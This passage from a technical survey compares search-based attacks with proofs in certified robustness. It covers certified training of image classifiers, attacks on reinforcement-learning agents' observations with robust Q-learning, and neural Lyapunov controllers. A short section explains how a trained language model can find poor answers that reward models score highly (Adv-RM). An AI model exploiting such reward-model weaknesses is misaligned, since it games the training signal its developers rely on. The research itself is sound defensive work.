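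Related methods combine search and bound at other points in the computation. CC-IBP averages the searched and bounded values of each rival class's lead, then computes the loss from the result. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first layers and PGD for the rest. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* argues that the exact form of the loss matters less than having one parameter that can move it smoothly from the searched value to the interval bound. It also finds that the setting closest to the true loss did not always give the best results.

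Since a low mixed loss doesn't show that U is low, a separate verifier has to supply any guarantee. Plain interval bounds are often too loose for this, and Mao and colleagues found them far wider than necessary on the networks with the highest certified accuracy at small radii. Researchers therefore use branch and bound, which takes much longer. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos needed 1,585 hours to run verification on one set of SABR networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and didn't change the comparison between methods.

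### Accuracy, attacks and proofs on the same images

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods with the same network design and careful tuning. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network of this design classifies 91.27 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training.

| Radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
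|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Intervals | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
| 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Intervals | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
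| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

"About 0" means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures are consistent with a true certification rate as high as 26 per cent. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used 500 images and up to 600 seconds for each. On an adversarially trained network, the verifier certified 1.2 per cent of them at radius 2/255 and none at 8/255.

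These low figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, so they don't show that the adversarially trained networks are unsafe. At radius 2/255, attacks left De Palma's network with 73.26 per cent accuracy, so its true robust accuracy could be from about 1 to 73 per cent. The true robust accuracy of the MTL-IBP network in the table is between 64.41 and 67.69 per cent. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust than the MTL-IBP one, but nobody has been able to prove it.

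The gap between attack and proof is narrow for certified networks partly because their outputs are smoother. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that about a third as many ReLUs switch on or off within the ball after interval training as after EDAC. Fewer switching ReLUs make both search and proof easier, which may be why MTL-IBP can use a one-step attack in training with little loss of performance.

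Results are much weaker on harder images. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's best method had an ordinary accuracy of 28.62 per cent and a certified accuracy of 14.12 per cent at radius 1/255.

### Does certified training make networks easier to attack?

Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy in nearly every comparison. More surprisingly, it can also lower accuracy under attack, even though its purpose is to make models resistant to attack. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with four certified methods, none of which used a mixture of search and bound. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

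| Images and ball | Adversarial training | Best certified method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 radius 1.25 | 90.8% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 49.4% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 30.2% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% |

A gap also appeared in an experiment that measured the true error, so a weak attack that missed mistakes on the adversarially trained networks could not have produced it. To study how the shape of the region of allowed changes affects the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues let the input move only along a limited number of randomly chosen lines, each of which they could search exhaustively. Adversarial training still did better, by up to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on artificial data consisting of points on two concentric spheres.

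They attribute the gap to undecided ReLUs, which loosen the bounds and can make training constrain the network too much. In their experiments, a larger radius or a smaller distance between the classes increased both the number of undecided ReLUs and the gap. But they could not change the number of undecided ReLUs alone, so the evidence for this cause is correlational.

The criticism applies less to mixtures of search and bound. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, interval training's accuracy under attack at radius 2/255 is 16 points below that of PGD training, while MTL-IBP's is less than 5 points below. At 8/255, SABR is 0.18 points above PGD training, a difference too small to matter on 10,000 test images, and both are well below EDAC.

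De Palma narrows the gap further by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network trains on a mixed loss plus a penalty for differences between its last hidden layer and the teacher's, covering both the original input and altered inputs in the ball. At radius 2/255, this raised the ordinary accuracy of CC-IBP from 79.83 to 81.59 per cent, its accuracy under attack from 69.03 to 70.62 per cent, and its certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 per cent. The teacher still had higher ordinary accuracy and higher accuracy under attack.

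Poor tuning had also made some older methods look worse than they are. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and raised the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP at radius 2/255 by nearly 6 points over the best published results. At 8/255, however, careful tuning showed that the field has advanced little. Plain interval training was still among the best methods when ordinary accuracy had priority, and the newer methods were only slightly better when certified accuracy did. De Palma's teacher also helped less at this radius. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit there, since better results come from networks designed so that their outputs can't change faster than their inputs.

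## Value functions and reward models in reinforcement learning

Unlike a classifier labeling a single image, an agent trained by reinforcement learning makes a long series of decisions. Its estimate of each decision's value depends on its estimates for the decisions that follow, so a small error in each search can add up to a large one.

### What the agent computes and what the adversary changes

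At each step, the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The rule it uses to choose is its policy, π. It receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Q-learning trains a network to estimate these values. Its Bellman update moves Q(s, a) towards

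r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′,

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the state-adversarial decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary replaces the agent's observation of the state s with some ŝ from a set B(s), usually a norm ball around s. The agent acts on ŝ, but the environment continues from s. For example, a car with a faulty position sensor steers by the sensor's reading and may hit a wall near its real position.

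The adversary tries to make the agent's action worth as little as possible, so the sign flips, and the function to maximise over the ball is

V(ŝ) = −Q(s, π(ŝ)).

The state inside Q is the true one, and only the action depends on the false observation. Minimising the value of the observed state is a different problem, as this example shows:

| Observation | Value of the observed state | Action the agent takes | Worth of that action in the true state |
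|---|---|---|---|
| The true state | 10 | Keep going | 10 |
| ŝ₁ | 2 | Brake | 9 |
| ŝ₂ | 10 | Accelerate | 1 |

A search for the worst-looking state picks ŝ₁, which costs the agent 1. The harmful observation is ŝ₂, which costs it 9.

### Attacks guided by a critic

Early attacks on agents made the best action less likely. That may do little harm. If three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, for example, the agent may switch from the first to the second. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik et al., 2017) instead aimed for the action with the lowest Q-value. The attack computes one gradient at the true state, tries random distances along the gradient direction, and keeps the observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.

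They compared this search along a line with random noise in all directions and with ordinary gradient descent, giving each the same number of tries. The tests included balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The search along a line did the most damage, followed by random noise and then gradient descent. Gradient descent doing worse than random noise suggests a fault in how it searched. One possible cause is that it returned the last point it reached instead of the best one.

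For agents with continuous actions, Pattanaik and colleagues followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which changes the state inside Q as well as the action. Suppose that π(ŝ) = ŝ, Q(s, a) = 2s − a and the true state is 0. If the agent observes ŝ, its action is worth Q(0, ŝ) = −ŝ, so an adversary trying to reduce that value should raise ŝ. But Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) = ŝ, so a search that minimizes it lowers ŝ, which raises the action's true value. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often when they held the state inside Q at its true value.

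Even with the right formula, the agent's own critic can mislead an attack. It may be inaccurate, its gradients may be masked, or it may have narrow dips where a tiny change of action appears to ruin the outcome but has no real effect. A better search would only find more of these dips, because the fault is in the critic. Some training methods don't produce a Q-function. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method for continuous actions, learns only the value of each state. An attack guided by that value has to search for the state with the lowest estimated value, which is the mistake in the table above.

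Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that don't use the agent's critic. The first, Robust Sarsa, trains a new critic on the finished agent's behavior. The critic's target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. A penalty on the largest change in Q within a small ball around each action smooths out the false dips. The second attack, maximal action difference, uses no critic and searches for the observation that changes the agent's action most. The difference in actions is at its minimum, zero, at the true state, so its gradient there is also zero and plain gradient ascent from that point would never move. The attack therefore adds random noise to each step.

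The table shows the average reward of ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes on three simulated walking tasks. The column for the agent's own critic uses the value of the observed state.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Own critic | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
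| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

On Walker2d, testing the agent only with its own critic would have suggested that attacks barely affected it. The largest change in action also did little harm there, so a large change does not necessarily lower the reward much. The smoothing penalty usually made attacks with the new critic stronger. On Hopper, these attacks lowered the reward to 2,757 without the penalty and to 779 with it. On Humanoid, however, they did more damage without the penalty, lowering the reward to 716, compared with 1,036 with it.

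All these attacks choose each observation separately, and the critic's estimates are for an agent that acts normally afterwards. An adversary might do slightly less harm now to steer the agent towards a state where the adversary can do more. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, finding the best adversary is a reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's action is the observation it supplies. Later researchers trained attackers this way. The lowest reward found by any such attack is still only an upper limit on the agent's worst-case reward.

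### How a small shortfall grows

Let J(s) be the true worst-case value of state s under a fixed policy. It satisfies

J(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the average of r + γJ(s′),

where the agent chooses its action from ŝ. Starting from any guess for J, repeated use of the right-hand side converges to the true values. If a guess is wrong by at most D in every state, the averages are wrong by at most γD, and so is their minimum. Each update therefore shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an exact minimum.

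Now suppose that a gradient search replaces the exact minimum and returns a value that is too high by at most e. If D is the largest error before an update, the largest error afterwards is at most γD + e. After many updates, the effect of the first guess disappears, and what remains is at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).

With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the final error can be as large as 5.

No tighter limit holds in general. In an environment with a single state, the agent might earn 0.95 per step under the worst observation and 1 under the observation the search finds. The true worst-case value is then 0.95/0.01 = 95, but the search gives 1/0.01 = 100.

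If no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 100. An error of 5 is small on that scale, but it can still change which action an agent chooses, because the values of two actions in the same state may differ by much less than 5. The derivation also requires e to bound the shortfall in every state, which an average over a sample doesn't establish. A verifier can supply a valid e for one state, since the shortfall is at most the gap between the value the search found and a proved upper bound, but covering every state of a large environment is much harder.

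### Training a Q-network to keep its choice

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward an adversary can take away. The loss in value is at most

2·(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·R·d,

where R is the size of the largest reward and d is the largest distance, over all states and allowed observations, between the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor in front of d is about 19,800. Values then lie between −100 and 100, so the formula is informative only if d is below about 0.01. A Q-learning agent always takes its top action, so d is 0 if no attack can change any action and 1 otherwise. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep actions stable, but it gives almost no guarantee to an agent whose actions are merely stable most of the time.

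For Q-networks, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Let a* be the top action in the true state. The penalty for that state is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*), −c },

where c is a small positive constant. This is the negative margin of a classifier with a* as the correct label, and it stops falling once a* leads by c throughout the ball. It treats all changes of action alike, whether they would cost the agent the game or nothing.

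They estimated the inner maximum with PGD, which never overestimates it, and with a convex relaxation that mixes interval and linear bounds, which never underestimates it. They tested both methods on four Atari games with a radius of 1/255, using ten-step PGD as the attack. An action is certified if a bound proves that no allowed observation can change it.

| Game | Inner problem solved by | Score, no attack | Score under attack | Certified actions |
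|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| Pong | Relaxation | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | PGD | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% |
| Freeway | Relaxation | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | PGD | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% |
| BankHeist | Relaxation | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | PGD | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | Relaxation | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

An ordinary agent under the same attack got the lowest possible score in Pong, zero in Freeway and 56 in BankHeist. Simply training the agent on attacked frames, as in adversarial training of classifiers, did not improve its scores under attack and lowered its normal scores.

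On Pong, the two versions have the same score under attack and differ only in their certificates. The PGD-trained agent's zero per cent means that the bounds couldn't rule out an attack changing its actions, not that such an attack exists. On the other three games, the attack exposed more weaknesses in the PGD-trained agent. Training took about 50 hours with the relaxation, compared with about 40 with PGD and 15 for an ordinary agent.

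Zhang and colleagues also attacked the relaxation-trained agents with 50 steps, and the agents' scores didn't fall further. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attack they describe starts at the true state and typically uses a step of ε divided by the number of steps. With that step size, 50 steps can move a pixel no farther than ten can, and a pixel reaches the limit of ε only if all its steps go in the same direction. The certificates for Pong and Freeway don't depend on the attack.

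Certifying individual actions doesn't necessarily certify the score of a whole game. If every action in a game is certified, the adversary can't change that game, but if n decisions are uncertified, with m possible actions at each, there may be mⁿ different games to check. In a game of 1,000 decisions with 47.5 per cent certified and two possible actions at each of the others, that is about 10¹⁵⁸ games. Even for Pong, the certificates cover only the games that Zhang and colleagues played, not every possible start. A high certified share also doesn't show that the actions are good, since an agent that always took the same action would have 100 per cent of its actions certified.

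Relaxation did not always do better than gradient search. For continuous actions, the penalty is on how far the action can move, and Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of estimating it, noisy gradient search and relaxation. Under the strongest attack on each agent, PPO agents trained with gradient search earned a reward of 6,074 on Humanoid and 1,403 on Hopper, compared with 4,690 and 1,224 for those trained with relaxation. In a second family of agents, relaxation did better on two tasks and gradient search on three. Unlike the Pong results, these figures come with no proof about the reward.

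### The consistent robust operator

Finding the best policy against the best adversary is harder than working with a fixed policy, as above, and Zhang and colleagues use a three-state environment to show that a best policy may not exist. The discount factor is 0.99, each state has two actions, and the adversary can disguise any state as any other. The policy that is best without attacks has value 100 from every state, but under attack its value is 0. Choosing actions at random has value 50 from every state, with or without attacks. Always taking the first action has value 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. No policy has value 100 from those two states and more than 0 from the third, so no policy is best from every state.

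Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that such cases are rare. They assume that, for each state, the best action under the true optimal Q-values is the same throughout the ball around that state, so the adversary's changes to what the agent sees don't affect which action is best. Under this assumption, they prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, so an agent can be robust without losing performance.

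The proof uses an operator that replaces the usual Bellman target with

r + γ·(average over s′ of min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of Q(s′, a(ŝ′))),

where a(ŝ′) is the action with the highest Q-value at ŝ′. The agent picks the action that looks best from the false observation, and the formula counts what that action is worth in the true state.

This operator doesn't shrink errors. Suppose that in the true state action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 0, but at one allowed observation their Q-values are 5.01 and 5. The agent picks A there, and the minimum is 10. If an error of 0.02 lowers 5.01 to 4.99, the agent picks B, the minimum falls to 0, and the target changes by 10γ. The limit of e/(1 − γ) for a fixed policy therefore doesn't apply when the policy changes with the Q-values.

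The extended version, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, restricts the adversary to observations that share the true state's best action. For smooth environments, it proves that repeated updates end within

2γεK/(1 − γ)

of the optimal values. K depends on how quickly rewards and transitions change with the state, and on the size of the values. With γ = 0.99, the expression is 198εK, and since K itself contains values that can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, the guarantee may be very loose.

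The assumption matters more than the operator. Li and colleagues show that it can fail only at states within ε of a tie between best actions or of certain jumps in the optimal values. They estimate that such states make up around εᵈ of the state space in d dimensions, which would be negligible. That estimate fits isolated points, but if the optimal values are continuous and the best action differs between neighbouring regions, the ties form a boundary between those regions. The states within ε of a flat boundary across a unit cube can fill 2ε of the cube in any number of dimensions. At ε = 1/255 that is still less than 1 per cent, but an agent may pass through such states often, and its decisions there may be important.

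Li and colleagues also explain why ordinary Q-learning produces fragile agents even though it aims for the same policy. Q-learning keeps the average error small, which still allows rare large errors. Suppose the states run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05, and the network picks the wrong action only in ten intervals of width 0.0001, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The network is wrong in only 0.1 per cent of states, but every state is within ε of one of these intervals. A random point within ε of a state has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in one.

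Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on the largest error in each ball,

max over ŝ in B(s) of |r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a)|,

and gives more weight to the transitions where this is high. They solved it both with PGD and with interval bounds.

| Game | Inner problem solved by | Score, no attack | Score under PGD | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| Pong | Intervals | 21.0 | 21.0 | 98.6% |
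| Freeway | PGD | 34.0 | 33.7 | 0% |
| Freeway | Intervals | 33.3 | 33.2 | 98.1% |
| BankHeist | PGD | 1,307 | 1,243 | 0% |
| BankHeist | Intervals | 1,350 | 1,348 | 97.4% |
| RoadRunner | PGD | 49,700 | 43,286 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | Intervals | 49,500 | 48,230 | 94.7% |

The gap between the two solvers is smaller than with Zhang and colleagues' penalty but in the same direction, and again only the bound leads to certificates. The share of actions certified also varies with the training. When Li and colleagues retrained Zhang and colleagues' relaxation version for RoadRunner, 81.9 per cent of its actions were certified, compared with 47.5 per cent in the original experiment.

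Tests by Li and colleagues suggest that searching the ball matters more than weighting the transitions, although the researchers attribute their method's robustness to its emphasis on the largest error. On BankHeist, training on the ordinary average error without a search gave a score of 27 under attack. Searching each ball but weighting all transitions equally raised the score to 1,316, and the full method reached about 1,357. On RoadRunner, though, the weighting made a substantial difference, raising the score under attack from 36,760 to 48,230.

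### Searching over actions

WocaR, a method that Liang and colleagues published in 2022, adds an estimate of worst-case value to ordinary training. It first bounds the set of actions that an attack could cause in a state, then searches that set for the action with the lowest Q-value. When actions are continuous, it searches by gradient descent, and Liang and colleagues report that 50 steps are enough to converge.

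Convergence means only that further gradient steps would change little. On the small example, with δ as the action and Q = −V, a run can converge at Q = −0.5 although the true minimum is −1. If the same 0.5 shortfall occurred at every time step, the worst-case value could be too high by 50 at γ = 0.99.

A loose bound on the set of actions includes some that no attack can cause, which makes the method's estimate too low, while an incomplete search makes it too high. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the agent's worst-case value. Replacing the gradient descent with a proved lower bound on Q over the set would at least make the estimate a valid lower bound for the critic in use.

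A related problem arises without any adversary, because the ordinary Bellman update needs the highest Q-value over all next actions. An Atari agent can evaluate every action, but a robot that sets its motors to any value between −1 and 1 has to search for the best one. If the search falls short of the maximum by e, the target is too low by γe, and by the same argument as before, the values can end up too low by γe/(1 − γ).

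CAQL (continuous action Q-learning), which Ryu and colleagues introduced in 2019, can use gradient ascent, a sampling method or an exact mixed-integer solver as its search method. They found that the exact solver led to better policies than the approximate methods when the Q-network was expressive enough. The exact solver is slower, so they also developed ways to speed it up.

Taking the exact maximum of a learned value function can overestimate the true value. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each of the network's estimates is off by +1 or −1 at random, the highest estimate is almost certainly +1. Pattanaik and colleagues mention this overestimation as a known weakness of Q-learning. A search that misses the maximum may hide some of the overestimation by accident, so improving the search can expose errors in the critic.

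### Whether robust training distorts the Q-values

Ezgi Korkmaz argued in 2026 that robust training distorts the values an agent assigns to its actions. The form of Zhang and colleagues' penalty makes this plausible. The penalty depends only on the gap between the top action's value and the others, so training can reduce it by lowering the other actions' values. Suppose two actions are really worth 10 and 9.9, and the network's estimate of the difference varies by 0.3 within the ball. To keep the top action ranked first throughout the ball, training has to raise the estimated gap above 0.3, even though the true gap is 0.1. The ordinary loss moves the estimates back toward the true values, but only for actions the agent has tried, and a trained agent seldom tries any but the top one.

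This kind of damage doesn't show up in a game's score, because the agent collects rewards only for the actions it takes. It matters if the top action becomes unavailable, or if another program uses the Q-values to plan. It also weakens critic-guided attacks, which search for the action with the lowest Q-value. If the Q-values rank the actions wrongly, the attack may select a fairly harmless one, and the agent will look more robust than it is.

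Li and colleagues offer evidence on both sides. They found that the normal scores of two earlier robust methods declined during training on BankHeist, which they attribute to penalties that conflict with the ordinary loss. Their own loss compares Q at every observation in the ball with the Bellman target, so it doesn't directly reward a wider gap, and the normal scores of agents trained with it did not decline. This result addresses Korkmaz's concern only in part, because it concerns scores and not the values of untried actions. They also cite Korkmaz's earlier finding, from 2023, that leading robust agents remain vulnerable along directions that don't depend on the particular policy.

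### Reward models and text

For a reward model, V is the score it gives to a language model's answer. "Nearby" is hard to define for text, because small changes in spelling can reverse the meaning and a complete rewording may preserve it.

One option is to search a norm ball around the vectors that represent the words. Gradients can be used there, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any text. A high value of V at such a point isn't a lower bound on the maximum over real text, because a language model couldn't write anything that corresponds to it. Moving each vector to the nearest word may remove the high value. An upper bound on V over the ball holds for every text inside it, but it may be loose because it also covers all the points between them.

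A search can also replace words directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an answer of 100 words has about 5 million variants that differ in one word and about 12 trillion that differ in two. The search can try only a small share of them, and gradients are only a rough guide to which replacements will help.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly and that are unlike the reward model's training data. The search is not limited to a ball around a point. The method, Adv-RM, found such answers for large reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Adding these answers to the training data made the reward models more robust and the later training of language models more stable.

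A high score alone doesn't show that this search has found a bad answer, because good answers should score highly too. Adv-RM therefore relies on disagreement between reward models to identify bad answers. If the models share a flaw, such as scoring long answers too highly, they all give the bad answer a high score and the search misses it. The search can also miss answers that its language model almost never writes. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model has already tried, so once one kind of high-scoring answer works, the model may produce variations on it and leave other weaknesses unexplored. A language model trained later against the same reward model starts with different tendencies and may find those weaknesses.

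## Learned Lyapunov functions: search first, then proof

Control engineers combine search and proof to show that a machine settles down. Suppose a network steers a drone that should return to a steady hover after a disturbance. The drone's state x lists quantities such as positions, angles and speeds. The hover is the equilibrium x*, and F(x) is the state one time step after x with the network in control.

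### The Lyapunov conditions

To prove that the system settles, its energy-like Lyapunov function W has to meet three conditions on a region S around x*:

1. W(x*) = 0, and W(x) > 0 at every other state in S.
2. W(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·W(x) at every state in S, where κ is a small positive constant.
3. If x is in S, so is F(x).

W then falls along every trajectory that starts in S. With κ = 0.1, W is at most 0.5 per cent of its starting value after fifty steps, so the state approaches x*. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to x*, and the three conditions imply that S lies inside it. In continuous time, the second condition requires W's rate of change along the motion to be negative, ∇W(x)·f(x) < 0, where f(x) is the velocity of the state.

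Researchers usually train W and the controller together. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build the first condition into the formula for W:

W(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(cI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁.

Here φ is a network, R is a trained matrix, I is the identity matrix, c is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Both terms are zero at x*, and the second is positive everywhere else, so only the other two conditions need checking.

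### A region instead of a ball

Let B be a box of states and let S be a level set within it, the states in B with W(x) < ρ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, write the violation as

V(x) = min{ρ − W(x), max(0, W(F(x)) − (1 − κ)W(x)) + D(F(x))},

where D measures how far the next state is outside the box. Outside the level set, ρ − W(x) is zero or negative, so states there never count as violations. If the maximum of V over B is at most 0, the second and third conditions hold throughout S.

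A one-dimensional example has F(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³, W(x) = x², κ = 0.1 and a box from −2 to 2. With ρ = 0.8, every state in S moves at least a tenth of the way to zero at each step, so there is no violation. With ρ = 1.5, S includes x = 1.1, where W rises from 1.21 to 1.48 in one step and V is 0.29. Starting from 1.1, the system moves to 1.22, then 1.51, then 2.46, which is outside the box.

This one region contains every state the claim covers, unlike the separate balls around images, so the claim doesn't depend on new states resembling the training data. But the region is large. The box for a common pendulum test allows angles of up to 12 radians, almost two full turns, in either direction, and a single linear bound over such a box is far too loose. Since most of these systems have only two to eight coordinates, a verifier can split the box itself into smaller boxes.

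The level set moves whenever training changes W, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, so V is defined on the whole box and includes the term ρ − W(x). Training could also remove violations by making W exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would shrink S to almost nothing. The loss therefore needs a term that rewards a large S.

Earlier methods required W to fall throughout the box, and took the largest level set that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues give an example in which each step shrinks a two-coordinate state by a tenth and W is the squared distance from the origin. In a box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, the older method certifies a circle of area 3.14, while theirs certifies the whole square, of area 4. On two drone models, the older requirement made proof impossible, because PGD always found states in the box where W did not fall.

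### The loop, and where a missed violation matters

Training on counterexamples alternates between search and correction. The version by Yang and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with a controller, a function W and a small box.
2. Run PGD downhill on W along the surface of the box, and set ρ to a multiple of the lowest value found.
3. Run PGD uphill on V from random states in the box, and add the end points to a dataset.
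4. Train the controller and W to lower V on the dataset. Extra loss terms draw chosen states into S and keep the weights small.
5. Repeat from step 2, gradually enlarging the box, until the search finds no violations.
6. Run a verifier over the whole box, and use bisection to find the largest ρ for which it succeeds.

A violation missed in step 3 only wastes time. A later round may find it, and if none does, the verifier will either fail or succeed only with a smaller ρ. An error in step 2 is also harmless, because the verifier checks whatever ρ it receives. But a violation missed in step 6 would make the claim false. The search can therefore be fast and unreliable as long as the final check is sound.

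### Three choices of searcher

In 2019, Chang and colleagues used a constraint solver for both the search and the proof. The solver either finds a state that satisfies a set of formulas or shows that none exists. According to Yang and colleagues, the method worked poorly with more than two coordinates.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), Wu, Clark and colleagues replace the constraint solver with mixed-integer programming. They search for violations by gradient first and use the slower mixed-integer solver only when that search fails, but training ends only when the solver has proved the conditions. The solver needs linear constraints, so they enclose the dynamics between linear bounds on small boxes. If the solver finds a violation that the true dynamics don't have, they split that box and try again.

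Wu and colleagues use interval bounds to compute the limits on each ReLU's input. These limits can't be arbitrary large numbers, because multiplying W by any positive constant gives another valid Lyapunov function, so its values have no fixed upper limit.

Yang and colleagues use only PGD during training and run α,β-CROWN afterwards. They also timed their verifier on controllers trained with the code of Wu and colleagues:

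| System | Coordinates | Mixed-integer programming | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

The last row compares speed on a check that covered the wrong region. Wu and colleagues meant to leave out only states in which every coordinate was below 0.1 in size, a millionth of the box. Yang and colleagues found that the code left out every state in which any coordinate was below 0.1 in size, about 47 per cent of the box. A trajectory can't reach the equilibrium without entering the excluded part. After the error was fixed, training on the aircraft no longer succeeded.

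### Training on bounds over the whole region

A network on which PGD finds no violations can still be slow to verify. Verification took Yang and colleagues 8.9 hours for a drone that senses its surroundings only by lidar. Shi and colleagues' method, CT-BaB (certified training with branch and bound), therefore includes the verifier's upper bound in the training loss.

1. Divide the box into sub-boxes, between about 12,000 and 58,000 to begin with.
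2. For each sub-box, compute an upper bound U on V by linear relaxation, and a searched value L with ten steps of PGD.
3. Train on the average of max(0, U + e) + λ·max(0, L + e), where e and λ are both 0.0001, plus a term that rewards a large S.
4. After each pass, halve every sub-box whose U is above 0, along the coordinate that gives the lowest loss.
5. After training, give the sub-boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the unproved ones further.

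In the one-coordinate example with ρ = 0.8, the interval bound on W(F(x)) − 0.9·W(x) for x between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.106, which doesn't prove that the expression is negative. Splitting the interval at 0.7 gives bounds of −0.052 and −0.011, which prove it on both halves.

The table compares CT-BaB with Yang and colleagues' loop, which trains on violations found by search. The size of the certified region is its volume, measured in the units of the state.

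| System | Coordinates | Proof time, Yang | Proof time, Shi | Region, Yang | Region, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
| Path following, wide steering | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, only angle observed | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.2 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 2.7 s | – | 1.35 |
| Aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s | – | 47.0 |
| Drone | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.4 |
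| Drone with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 6.7×10⁻⁹ | 1.1×10⁻⁶ |

The last region is 164 times larger, but in eight dimensions that is a stretch of only 1.9 times in each direction. It still fills only about 0.1 per cent of its box.

Much of the time saved comes from reusing the sub-boxes. When α,β-CROWN had to start again from the whole box, it had not finished the proof for the lidar drone after 12 hours. CT-BaB takes longer to train on the larger systems. Training and proof together took 2.8 hours for the lidar drone, compared with 9.0 for the loop. For the simpler drone, CT-BaB was slower than the loop, taking 1.5 hours compared with 1.2.

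### Finding the region before removing violations

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, still trained on violations found by search but added a stage before it. They argue that this training loop can only refine a controller that already nearly works, and that a fixed box limits the region.

The first stage uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. Let s(t) be the distance from the equilibrium at time t on the trajectory that starts at x, and define

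W(x) = tanh(a·∫ s(t)ᵖ dt), integrated over all future time,

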